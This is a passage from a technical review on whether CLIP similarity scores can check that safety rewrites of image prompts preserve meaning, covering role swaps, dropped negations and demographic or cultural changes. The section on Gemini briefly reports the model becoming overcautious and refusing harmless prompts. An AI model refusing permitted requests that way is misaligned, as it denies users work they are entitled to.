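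This argument assumes that embeddings add up. To recognize what is in a picture, a model only has to score the objects present above those absent, and many embedding positions other than the sum in step 1 would allow that. Step 2 assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction, apart from random noise. That assumption already rules out binding, which an encoder could represent by shifting cars in one direction and dogs in another.

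Lo shows that closely related requirements can all be met. Every picture can score higher with the objects in it than with any others, and higher with its own caption than with that of any other scene, including the swap. This is possible as long as no scene has more objects than half the number of dimensions, which is 256 objects for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. But Lo's scenes consist only of objects and their properties, so this result doesn't answer the parts of the proof about spatial relations and negation.

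Those parts also rest on debatable assumptions. For negation, Kang and colleagues require that a text and its negation be less similar than any other pair of texts. This makes the embedding of "not x" the exact opposite of x's embedding, −t(x). "Not x" and "not y" are then exactly as similar as x and y, but another condition requires the negations to be more similar. Dropping the first requirement would avoid this contradiction, and there is a good reason to drop it, since "weapons" and "no weapons" share a subject and two unrelated texts don't. For spatial relations, the proof fixes each picture's position by adding the embeddings of captions that fit and subtracting those that don't, which is only one way to arrange the space.

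Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, had already proved a similar result for descriptions, negation, "and" and "or" together. That result requires a score of exactly 1 for every description that fits a picture and −1 for every description whose negation fits. A judge can rank pictures correctly without such extreme scores.

Uselis and colleagues answered the claim by training small two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes and testing them on objects whose combinations of properties had never appeared in training. Out of 125,000 possible objects, models trained on 30% did worse than chance at binding, while models trained on 40% were almost perfect. The successful models combined properties in a way that resembles multiplication, so "red" changed each object differently, contrary to step 2 of the proof. In the main experiments, both encoders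 read lists of symbols instead of real pictures and sentences, but the researchers report similar results with images.

One limit may remain even for better-trained models. Lo studied a family of encoders that build the embedding of a long description by repeatedly averaging those of its parts. If each level has b parts, the effect of a swap D levels down shrinks to

2 / b^D

In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions and two parts per level, only about two levels of nesting stay above the noise. That would be a problem for long prompts with clauses inside clauses. The result applies only to this family of encoders, and the proof for a finite number of dimensions is still missing one step.

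The formal arguments therefore don't show that similarity scores must always miss binding. Today's encoders miss it mostly because of how people trained them.

### Repairs

Ordinary training seldom includes swapped captions, so the obvious fix is to add them as "hard negatives". NegCLIP, the standard example, improves to 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps, but the table above shows no gain on CLEVR-bind and almost none on spatial relations. Hard negatives can also reduce accuracy. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on simple synthetic captions, its accuracy on SugarCrepe's object swaps fell from 60.2% to 50.0%, which is chance.

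Koishigarina and colleagues found a method that needs less compute, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a single matrix to transform the text embeddings before the comparison. The training again used rearranged captions as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the simple scenes in the CLEVR dataset, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, almost as high as NegCLIP's. Accuracy at classifying pictures of single objects fell slightly. A safety researcher could apply this method to stored CLIP embeddings without computing them again.

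Kang and colleagues replace the single cosine with a grid that compares every word with every patch of the picture, and train a small network to compute a score from it. Their best version scored 63.7% on What'sUp, twice CLIP's score. But a version adapted to everyday language scored only 63.8% on the natural sentences in SugarCrepe's object swaps, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

Alshehri and colleagues score each object separately and apply the "and" or "or" outside the model. This should help detect a missing soldier, but it can't detect who is treating whom, because both people are present either way.

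F-CLIPScore, which Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, looks for individual words that the picture contradicts. CLIP's text encoder has attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the embedding of the whole text. The method calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the image-text cosine, multiplies this by the weight, and averages the results over the last three layers. A word with a value w below a slightly negative threshold counts as contradicted. The score is then

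F-CLIPScore = (1 − cosine) × (sum of w over the contradicted words)

so it is zero if no word is contradicted and negative otherwise.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on FOIL, a set of captions in which one noun has been replaced with a similar one, such as "bicycle" in place of "car". With a large CLIP model, the method found the wrong word 84% of the time. It was also better than CLIPScore at ranking faulty captions below correct ones, with an average precision of 0.806 compared with 0.763 (1 would be perfect). With the smaller ViT-B/32 model, average precision rose only from 0.707 to 0.714.

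F-CLIPScore did worse than plain CLIPScore on HAT, a set of 400 AI-written captions in which people had marked the mistakes. Plain CLIPScore had an average precision of 0.385, while F-CLIPScore had 0.355 with the same CLIP model and 0.360 with the larger one. The errors in HAT are more varied than single wrong nouns, and probably closer to what a rewriter would produce.

### The role swap in the field hospital

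None of these benchmarks contains a safety rewrite, so applying their results to the nurse and soldier is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because swapping the roles is the same kind of change that the benchmarks test.

Suppose a rewriter swaps the roles, the generator draws a soldier treating a nurse, and the developer compares the picture with the user's original prompt. Winoground's image score is the best guide here because it also fixes the text and varies the picture. ARO and SugarCrepe fix the picture and vary the caption. CLIP's image score was 7.8% on the Winoground examples that swap objects. By the same arithmetic as before, it chose the right picture for a given caption at most 54% of the time. If the nurse prompt is typical, the wrong picture would score higher than a faithful one almost half the time.

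Role swaps are even harder to catch with a similarity gate, because it scores each picture alone, and scores also vary with the subject, the style and the length of the text. A threshold strict enough to reject most role swaps would probably reject nearly as many faithful pictures.

Comparing the two prompts directly may work no better. If swapping roles moves an embedding about as far as swapping colors, the original and swapped prompts would have a CLIP cosine of about 0.97. Cheng and colleagues reported an average of 0.94 between original and rewritten prompts, so the role swap would score higher than their average rewrite. Lo measured only color swaps, and different versions of CLIP give somewhat different cosines, so the exact figures may not apply here.

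F-CLIPScore probably wouldn't help either. The wrong picture contains everything the user's prompt mentions (a male nurse, a soldier, treatment and a field hospital), so no single word is false and the method has nothing obvious to flag. It is more likely to catch the changed gender, because a picture of a female nurse contradicts the word "male".

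## Do image-text scores register negation?

Requests that reach a safety system often contain prohibitions, such as "no weapons in view" or "without blood". VALOR has a separate category for them. A rewriter can easily drop or reverse such a phrase, because it names what the safety system screens for. If the rewriter drops only the "no", a score that mainly reflects which things a text mentions will hardly change. Worse, tests suggest that CLIP tends to score a forbidden object as if it were requested.

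### How NegBench tests negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 test examples based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each photograph, they listed objects it shows and missing objects that often appear alongside them. They then wrote captions that affirm some objects and deny others, and had a language model vary the wording.

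NegBench has two main tasks. In the retrieval task, an ordinary caption is extended with a statement that something is absent (for example, that there is no fork), and the model succeeds if the right picture is among its top five results. In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses among four descriptions of one picture, only one of which is true, so random guessing scores 25%.

OpenAI's original CLIP had the best multiple-choice result, 39% on COCO photographs. Most other models scored close to 25%. The newer SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that larger versions of CLIP don't help, although in a table in their appendix, the largest version scored 32% on COCO and the smallest scored 24%.

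CLIP handles negation even less well than the 39% suggests, because some of the correct answers contain no negation. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the test and sorted the COCO questions by type. CLIP was right 69.1% of the time when the correct description was purely affirmative, 39.3% when it affirmed one object and denied another, and 6.8% when it was purely negative. On VOC2007, another set of photographs, CLIP was right 3.3% of the time when the correct description was purely negative.

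Random guessing would score much higher than 3.3%. One NegBench picture contains a motorbike but no person, and its four descriptions amount to "no person", "a person but no motorbike", "a person" and "no motorbike". The first three all mention a person, so a model that ignores the word "no" picks the last, which is false. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias, and they found that most of the models often chose descriptions that deny the presence of a visible object.

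Medical models have the same weakness. Alhamoud and colleagues tested BioMedCLIP and CONCH on chest X-rays, first on which of two conditions an X-ray showed, and then on whether or not it showed one particular condition. Accuracy was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH on the second question, which included a negation. CONCH is a pathology model, so its result on X-rays may not reflect its normal use.

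### Captions rarely mention what is missing

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, looked for the cause in the training data. They searched LAION-400M, a public dataset that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP, and found negation in 2.91 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70%. People seldom mention in a caption what a picture doesn't show. Even when a caption contains negation, the negation often isn't about the picture, as in one caption about a recipe for ribs that will not fail and another about changing a car battery without losing settings.

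Contrastive training makes the shortage of negated captions worse. At a rate of about 0.7%, a batch of 32,768 captions would include about 230 with a negation, but "a kitchen with no toaster" will almost never appear in the same batch as "a kitchen with a toaster". The model can therefore match images to captions without learning much about negation, just as it can without learning much about word order.

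The scarcity of negated captions in training data seems to explain only part of the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million negated captions and retrained CLIP on them. Its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, so it still gets nearly half of them wrong. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the trouble also lies in how these models compare images with texts.

### What retrieval tests measure

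Researchers disagree about how to measure the problem as well as what causes it. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, argue that retrieval tests can't show whether a model understands negation. NegBench counts only one picture as correct for each query, but many COCO pictures show a clean, empty kitchen with no person in it, so a model can lose points for returning a different picture that also fits. The scores can also fail to reflect serious errors. CoN-CLIP, a model retrained on negated captions, returned pictures of a toilet when the query was a kitchen with no fridge, yet its recall on NegBench was slightly higher than CLIP's.

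Sammani and colleagues instead asked Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, whether each retrieved picture fits the rest of the query and whether it contains the denied object. The table gives their results for the top-ranked picture on NegBench's COCO queries. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Fits the scene | Fits and lacks the denied object | Share of fitting pictures that lack it |
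|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP retrained on NegBench's captions | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP clearly leads on the combined measure, but nearly all of its lead comes from matching the scene. Among pictures that match the scene, the negated object is absent about equally often for all four models. CLIP's 85% doesn't show that it registers negation, because most pictures of a given scene would lack any particular object anyway. The new test is fairer than recall, but it needs a baseline for how often the object would be missing by chance.

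An experiment by Pokhrel and colleagues supports the criticism of retrieval tests. They deleted the negated phrase from each COCO query, so that "a kitchen with no toaster" became "a kitchen", and the share of queries for which CLIP ranked the right picture first rose from 24.95% to 29.41%. Combining the rankings from two phrasings of the query raised it to 31.74%. Only their last step uses the negation, by penalizing pictures that seem to show the negated object. It added 1.5 points on COCO and 0.2 on a set of videos. A system can therefore get most of the available gain by discarding the negation, as a careless rewriter does.

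Retrieval gains are still common evidence that a model registers negation. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that its version of CLIP raises the sum of several recall scores on NegBench from 326 to 362. That gain could come from better handling of "no" or just from better matching of everything else.

### Where the "no" gets lost

CLIP's text encoder registers the word "no". In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) ran CLIP on sentences such as "There are giraffes" and replaced its internal values, one word position and layer at a time, with those from "There are no giraffes". The replacements that changed the score showed where the encoder carries the negation. In the earliest layers it is at the word "no", and from the fourth layer on it moves to the end of the sentence, where CLIP forms its summary of the text.

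CLIP chose the true sentence only 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quantmeyer and colleagues also found that the parts of the encoder that respond most to "no" behaved much the same whether CLIP's answer was right or wrong.

Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's internal values to tell the original captions from the negated ones. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. Its weights define what Sammani and colleagues call the negation direction in the encoder's internal space.

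A classifier can reach the 99% figure just by detecting a word like "no" or "without" in a caption, even if it can't identify which object the word applies to.

Alshehri and colleagues found that negation has little effect on CLIP's similarity scores. For the query "a X", where X is an object, CLIP scored a picture containing X above one without it 88% of the time. For "no X", it correctly scored the picture without X higher only 11.2% of the time. CLIP ranked pictures almost identically for the two queries, with a correlation of 0.94. For "neither A nor B", pictures with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair of objects tested.

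Adding "not" does change the text embedding. It moves it by 0.31 on average, as a fraction of the embedding's length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X". To find out whether this change is useful, Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding of the negated text into two parts:

t(λ) = s + λr

Here s is the part that lies along the embedding of "X", r is the remainder, and λ = 1 gives CLIP's ordinary embedding. When Alshehri and colleagues increased λ, the success rate on simple denials rose from 12% to about 66%. The remainder therefore contains a usable signal, but the part that represents the object normally outweighs it. They conclude that CLIP encodes negation but that the similarity score, which roughly averages the evidence for each object, does not apply it.

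That explanation fits simple denials better than compound ones. For "neither A nor B", the remainder itself gave higher scores to pictures with the unwanted objects, so amplifying it didn't help. In that case the problem is what the encoder has learned.

A single similarity score can handle simple negation in principle. If the encoder gave "no X" the exact opposite of the embedding of "X", the cosine similarity would be highest for the pictures least like X. A request that mixes wanted and unwanted content, such as "a nurse in a tent, no gun", is harder, because a close match on the nurse and the tent can outweigh the presence of a gun.

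The image embeddings seem to be less of a problem. LLaVA, a chat model that combines one of CLIP's image encoders with a language model, did much better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions. CLIP's image encoder evidently captures enough of a picture's contents for another model to answer correctly.

### What the repairs gain and cost

Retraining on negated captions is the most common repair. Other methods leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and change how the score uses them. The table compares several methods on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice questions, the "no X" test and recall for ordinary COCO captions. The figures come from Alshehri and colleagues, except those in the two rows for NAES, Pokhrel and colleagues' method.

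| System | NegBench (COCO) | "No X" test | Ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | |
| CLIP | 39.3% | 11.2% | 55.3% |
| CoN-CLIP (retrained) | 25.7% | 17.2% | 52.3% |
| NegationCLIP (retrained) | 31.0% | 19.0% | 68.6% |
| CLIP with NegBench's captions (retrained) | 54.5% | 12.7% | 54.7% |
| NegCLIP with NegBench's captions (retrained) | 56.2% | 10.9% | 69.6% |
| LCSE (scores objects separately) | 60.3% | 88.7% | 55.2% |
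| NAES, each description alone | 70.3% | Not reported | Unchanged |
| NAES, descriptions compared | 78.7% | Not reported | Unchanged |

None of the retrained models reaches 20% on the "no X" test, so the gains on NegBench's questions don't carry over to the simplest kind of negation. NegationCLIP, developed by Park and colleagues, probably has high recall partly because it was trained on COCO captions. Its ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.0%.

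Alhamoud and colleagues found that retraining on NegBench's negated captions lowered recall on ordinary COCO captions only from 54.8% to 54.2%. But retraining on the same pictures with their original captions raised it to 58.8%, about 4.6 points higher than with the negated captions. On videos, retraining on the negated captions lowered recall from 50.6% to 46.9% for ordinary queries, and from 45.8% to 43.9% even for queries with a negation.

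*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) suggests that retrained models do poorly outside their own tests because they improve mainly on one of two kinds of denial. A text can falsely deny something the picture shows or truly deny something it lacks. CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, which tests false denials, but only 55.2% on NegRefCOCOg, which tests true ones. Plain CLIP scored 57.7% on NegRefCOCOg, and guessing would score 50%. NegationCLIP improved on true denials but hardly at all on false ones.

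Xu trained on both kinds and got 99.6% and 64.6%, and recall on ordinary captions also rose. The near-perfect figures mean little because, as Park and colleagues point out, the negated caption in CC-Neg is always the wrong one, so a model can succeed by rejecting any caption that contains a "no".

*Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two small trained networks to an unchanged CLIP. One extracts the negated content from the text, and the other sets how heavily to penalize images that match it. This method, CLIPGlasses, scored 96.6% on CC-Neg but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions.

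The NegBench result is probably not comparable with plain CLIP's 39%, though it is lower. Xiao and colleagues give NegCLIP's score as 10.2%, which matches a table in NegBench's appendix where plain CLIP gets only 16.3%. Ordinary performance dropped slightly, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 53.9% to 53.3%, compared with 51.0% for CoN-CLIP.

**Steering.** Sammani and colleagues push the encoder's internal summary of a text, h, a little way along the negation direction:

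h′ = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

where w is the direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength of the push. They do this at every layer. The best strength they found was 0.13, and stronger steering distorted the rest of the meaning and made the results worse.

Steering raised the share of top-ranked pictures that passed both questions from 44.9% to 54.3% on 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. CLIP retrained on NegBench's captions was slightly ahead on that measure with two of the three judge models, although the paper describes steering as better than all the alternatives. Steering's advantage was clearer when any of the top five pictures could count.

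Sammani and colleagues also tested queries for unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, but they used only ten. Steering ranked a correct picture first for eight of them, CLIP for six, and the retrained models for five or fewer.

**Scoring objects separately.** The method that Alshehri and colleagues use for "and" and "or", called LCSE, also handles denials. A language model marks which objects the text denies, and ordinary arithmetic applies the "no" to CLIP's separate scores for them. Alshehri and colleagues call this factored inference. For a text that only denies X, their formula simplifies to

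new score = s − 2(s_X − 0.22)

where s is the ordinary cosine for the whole text and s_X is the cosine between the picture and "X". Suppose, hypothetically, that an armed scene has a cosine of 0.27 with "no weapons" and 0.28 with "weapons", while an unarmed scene has 0.19 and 0.18. CLIP would rank the armed scene higher. The new scores are 0.15 for the armed scene and 0.27 for the unarmed one, so the order reverses.

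The 88.7% in the table comes from the separate object scores alone, before LCSE combines them with the ordinary cosine. Reversing CLIP's ranking for "no X" would give almost exactly the same figure.

The correction barely reduces ordinary performance because it applies only to texts with logical words, which 97.5% of COCO captions lack. But the method depends on a threshold of 0.22 to separate present from absent objects. When Alshehri and colleagues lowered it to 0.18, accuracy on simple denials in their own benchmark fell from 88.0% to 58.3%. LCSE also does worse with objects that CLIP has trouble recognizing.

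NAES also scores the denied object separately from the rest of the text. Its best result, 78.7%, requires comparing all four descriptions and takes about 4.6 times as long as plain CLIP. In tests with six or eight descriptions, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 16 points. The 70.3% NAES achieves when scoring each description alone is a better guide for checking a single rewrite, because there are no competing descriptions to compare.

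### The lost "no" in the field hospital

Suppose a rewriter changes "with no weapons in view" to "with weapons in view", and the developer compares the resulting picture with the user's original prompt. A picture with a nurse, a soldier, a field hospital and several rifles shows everything the original prompt names, including weapons, while a faithful picture has no weapons. If CLIP treats this prompt like the ones in the tests, the picture with rifles will tend to score higher.

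This makes a lost "no" a worse problem for similarity scores than a role swap, where CLIP chooses at close to chance. A high score suggests that the picture has the right general subject, but it isn't evidence that the prohibition survived. Between two otherwise similar pictures, the one that violates the prohibition probably scores higher. Raising the threshold of a similarity gate would then reject more faithful pictures than unfaithful ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the "no X" test used very short texts, and in a longer prompt the mention of weapons affects the score less.

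The same bias could affect training. IPR rewards a rewriter for similarity between the new picture and the original prompt, so for this prompt the similarity part of the reward may favor drawing weapons. Only the safety part would discourage this, and only if its classifier flags the rifles.

Comparing the two prompts directly wouldn't help much either. The CLIP cosine between "X" and "not X" is about 0.95, and probably higher when the two appear in long prompts that are otherwise identical. The reversed prompt would therefore score at least as high as the average rewrite in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Text-only encoders may separate "X" from "not X" better.

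Even a faithful rewrite can produce the wrong image, because several image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Park and colleagues found that replacing this encoder with NegationCLIP's made generators better at leaving things out. With the ordinary encoder, the generator may draw weapons because the prompt mentions them, even if only to exclude them, and the picture may then get a high CLIP score for the same reason.

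As with the gun on the table, the developer could instead compare the picture separately with "a male nurse treats a soldier in a field hospital" and with "weapons". This check relies on recognizing objects, which CLIP does fairly well, but it can still miss a rifle half hidden behind a stretcher. Pokhrel and colleagues warn that weak evidence of an object is not proof of its absence, and they have not tested their method for verifying arbitrary denials. The check also works only when the user forbids an object. If the prompt allowed a rifle in the tent but said that the soldier must not be holding it, finding a rifle would not show whether the picture followed the prompt.

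## Do the scores notice changes to people and cultures?

The remaining failure in the field hospital example is the rewrite that turns the male nurse into a female one. A similarity score may miss a change like this, whether to gender, ethnicity, age or culture, that the user never asked for. It may also favor pictures of some groups over equally correct pictures of others. The two problems need separate tests, because fixing one can make the other worse.

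### Rewriters that add demographic details

Many prompts don't specify who should be in the picture, and image models then default to stereotypes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that by default the model mostly drew people who appeared white, female and young. To counter this, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT, which rewrites users' requests as prompts for DALL-E 3, to describe a wider range of people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the instructions emphasize professions and require that "gender and race are specified and in an unbiased way".

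ChatGPT should do this only when the prompt is "ungrounded", meaning it leaves such details open. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting may still alter a prompt's meaning. In one of its examples, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the background as well as his ethnicity. In another, a rewrite about a palace of tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd of potatoes.

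ChatGPT also removes the names of public figures, which is closer to ordinary safety rewriting. Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician", which keeps his age, ethnicity and profession. Kim Jong-un became just "a political leader", with no mention of his nationality, age or gender. Keeping more of these details might have recreated his likeness, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was avoidable.

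OpenAI graded its rewriting by accuracy on several tasks representing the behavior it wanted. The version it released scored 64.0, while the best version, which passed each prompt through a second language model, scored 77.1. OpenAI chose the simpler version partly because it was faster. The system card gives no similarity scores for the rewrites.

### Prompts that already settle who should appear

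For a prompt like "a doctor", a doctor of any gender or ethnicity fits, so bias appears only across many pictures, such as when nearly all the doctors are men. A similarity score for one picture can't show this bias, and ideally it would be the same whatever the doctor's gender or ethnicity.

Rewriting can work well for such prompts. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested prompts about jobs and generated four images for each. With the original prompts, eight sets contained no women and four contained no men. After ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, one set lacked the underrepresented gender, compared with none for Claude's rewrites and seven for Llama's.

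Other prompts determine who should appear without describing those people. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. That makes sense for "football players", but the tuning didn't account for prompts such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for historical settings. The model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both.

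Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this kind of error on 756 test cases about participants in historical events. They tested two phrases asking for diversity by adding each to the prompts, used a classifier to estimate the race and gender of every face, and compared the results with facts from Wikipedia. With DALL-E 3, accuracy about which racial groups took part fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% with either phrase. When they also retrieved the historical facts and put them in the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with no diversity phrase.

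The paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, is less reliable. It matches the average of four relative changes for DALL-E 3. The two gender changes are both above 300% because their baseline is only 5.22 percentage points. One of the gender rows also has the same four numbers as a row for Stable Diffusion, which is probably a copying error.

Newer rewriters are designed to follow what the user specified. FairPro, the method in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), keeps the gender in "a male art teacher" and varies only what the prompt leaves open. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose the target proportions, and splits "a doctor" into prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" to match statistics for the chosen country or for the world. A rewriter can easily find the word "male" in a prompt, but a prompt about Vikings is harder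 because the rewriter has to know who the Vikings were.

### Similarity checks on demographic changes

Several fairness papers report similarity scores as evidence that the rest of the prompt was preserved. *FairGen* (2024) rebalances the racial groups in pictures of "a sportsman" and reports the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. *FairImagen* (2025) reports CLIPScore under the name "Accuracy". In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025), prompting to reduce gender bias gave a CLIP score of 28.51, close to the 28.24 of VILA-U, an unmodified model.

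A developer should want a stable score when the prompt leaves race or gender open. But the score would also be stable if CLIP couldn't distinguish men from women, so these results don't show whether the score would change if a rewrite altered something the user specified.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) goes further and uses similarity to help decide which rewrites to accept. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt with the help of a database of stereotypes and cultural facts, then rates the result for bias. The system accepts a rewrite if the rating is at least 0.75 and the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original prompts is at least 0.80. In the paper's main example, the original prompt specifies no gender or age, and the rewrite adds "male" and "middle-aged". The paper describes this as a limitation.

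The gate is weaker than it appears. The researchers chose both thresholds on 20 prompts to reduce bias as much as possible while keeping a second automatic measure of meaning within a limit. That doesn't test whether 0.80 separates faithful from unfaithful rewrites. If all five attempts fail, the published algorithm still returns the last rewrite.

For a prompt like "a female nurse", *KG-FairDiff* instructs the rewriter to keep the stated gender. As in VALOR, preserving what the user specified depends on this instruction, because a rewrite can have a cosine similarity above 0.80 whether it fills in a detail the user left open or contradicts one they specified.

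A direct test would change only the gender or ethnicity the user specified and record how often the score falls. No published study seems to have done this for safety rewriting, and the nearest evidence comes from image captions.

### Gender bias in CLIPScore

For *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023), Qiu, Dou and colleagues collected 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, doing 52 activities and with 39 objects. They gave each image two captions that differ only in gender, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". CLIPScore passes if it gives the true caption the higher score.

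A concept counts as biased if CLIPScore's accuracy differs significantly between pictures of men and women. By this test, 54.86% of the concepts were biased. CLIPScore was more accurate for women with "makeup artist" and "necklace", and more accurate for men with "miner" and "basketball". The percentage doesn't measure the size of these differences. Some may be modest, because most concepts have more than 150 images and larger samples can make small differences significant.

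Qiu and colleagues then used FIBER, a captioning model, to describe the images. It got the gender wrong 6.3% of the time. They corrected the wrong captions by swapping "man" and "woman", but CLIPScore rated the uncorrected version higher in 53.7% of cases. CLIPScore's error rate should be lower on ordinary images, because FIBER had already gotten these wrong and some may be ambiguous. But a verifier is most useful on images that other models get wrong.

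Using CLIPScore as a training reward for FIBER raised its CLIPScore from 69.7 to 72.7, but its gender errors on the same images also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. Qiu and colleagues also report a rise in gender errors on COCO, from 1.4% to 1.6%, but this could easily be chance because the confidence interval around the 1.4% runs from 0.92% to 1.88%. The effect is small, but it suggests a risk for rewriters such as IPR, whose training reward also includes CLIP similarity.

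To correct this, they add CIDEr, which measures the overlap in wording between a caption and a reference caption. The combined score showed no bias on any concept, because the reference contains the correct gender. In safety rewriting, the user's prompt could serve as the reference, and the overlap would fall if "female" replaced "male". But like any count of shared words, it would fall even further for the faithful paraphrase of the nurse prompt.

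### Scores that favor national stereotypes

For nationality, there is evidence that images score higher when they include a detail nobody requested. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro to generate 2,060 images of people from 206 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. No prompt mentioned clothing, but 28.4% of the images showed people in traditional dress, including 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa.

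Rewriting probably contributed to this. When asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, OpenAI's system added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", a traditional dish and a kitchen with geometric patterns to the prompt. The word "traditional" appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of DALL-E 3's images with traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of its other images.

Alsudais scored each image against several versions of its prompt with CLIP, GPT-4.1 mini and ALIGN, another model that matches images with texts. Images with traditional dress scored significantly higher when the prompt named the country, but the advantage shrank or reversed when it didn't. A rewriter that puts a Saudi cook in traditional dress may therefore raise the similarity score against the user's original prompt by adding a stereotype. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same tendency, so using a newer model won't necessarily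 remove it.

The images with traditional dress come largely from different countries than the rest, so some of the difference could come from how strongly a model responds to particular country names. Changing only the clothes in each picture and scoring both versions would separate the effect of dress from the effect of country names.

In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) generated 9,000 images that place people from five countries at landmarks, such as a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge. With their best English system, the average CLIP similarity between image and caption ranged from 0.29 for Spanish people to 0.32 for Indian people. Among adults, it was 0.31 for women and 0.29 for men. With a multilingual system, it was 0.31 for English captions but only 0.14 for Hindi ones. These gaps could come from the image generator, CLIP or both. The Hindi gap may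 largely reflect how well the scoring model processes Hindi.

To measure fairness, they change a detail such as "boy" to "girl" in caption c, generate a new picture I′ from the new caption c′, and calculate

|S(c, I) − S(c′, I′)|

where S is the similarity score and I is the original picture. A small difference counts as fair. But like the stable scores in the fairness papers, it could also mean that CLIP can't tell boys from girls.

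Their test of knowledge about landmarks is more useful for verification. It changes the landmark named in the caption but keeps the picture, and measures how far the score falls:

S(c, I) − S(c′, I)

The same calculation with gender or nationality in place of the landmark would measure what a verifier needs to know. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that plausible surroundings can raise a picture's score even when the landmark is wrong.

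### Five rounds of cultural editing

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports a case in which similarity scores and human ratings moved in opposite directions. The researchers generated pictures of subjects such as weddings, food and houses in six countries. Five AI image editors then applied the same instruction five times in a row, for example to make the picture represent a traditional wedding in Korea. Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, rated the original picture and the results of rounds one, three and five. They rated image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

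Over the five rounds, this human score fell by an average of 44.2%, while the mean CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2. The two measures still had a positive correlation of 0.42, which is possible if, within each round, the pictures experts preferred also tended to have higher CLIPScores.

The exact figures are doubtful. A CLIPScore of 3.0 is impossible on the original scale, where the maximum is 2.5, and the study doesn't specify its scale. Its detailed results give final CLIPScores between 1.86 and 2.06 and an average rise of 0.7%, whereas a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 is nearly 7%. The detailed human scores show an average fall of about 41%, not 44.2%. Both sets of figures still show human scores falling steeply while CLIPScore stays flat or rises slightly.

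The next table averages the detailed results over the six countries.

| Editor | Change in human score | Change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −3.1% | −0.7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | −48.1% | +1.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | −48.7% | +3.3% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | −49.8% | +1.9% |
| NextStep-1 | −54.2% | −2.9% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the only editor whose human score did not fall much, but three of the others did better on CLIPScore. A developer who chose an editor by the change in CLIPScore would have picked Qwen-Image-Edit, whose human score fell by almost half.

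It is less clear how much of the decline was cultural, because repeated editing probably damaged the pictures in general. Image quality makes up half of the human score, and the human score had a correlation of 0.78 with an automatic aesthetic score that isn't designed to judge culture. The human score also fell about as much for pictures of the United States (54%) as for pictures of Nigeria (55%). The same study found that image models produce American-looking scenes when the prompt names no country, so if lost cultural detail were the main cause, the score should have fallen less for the American pictures.

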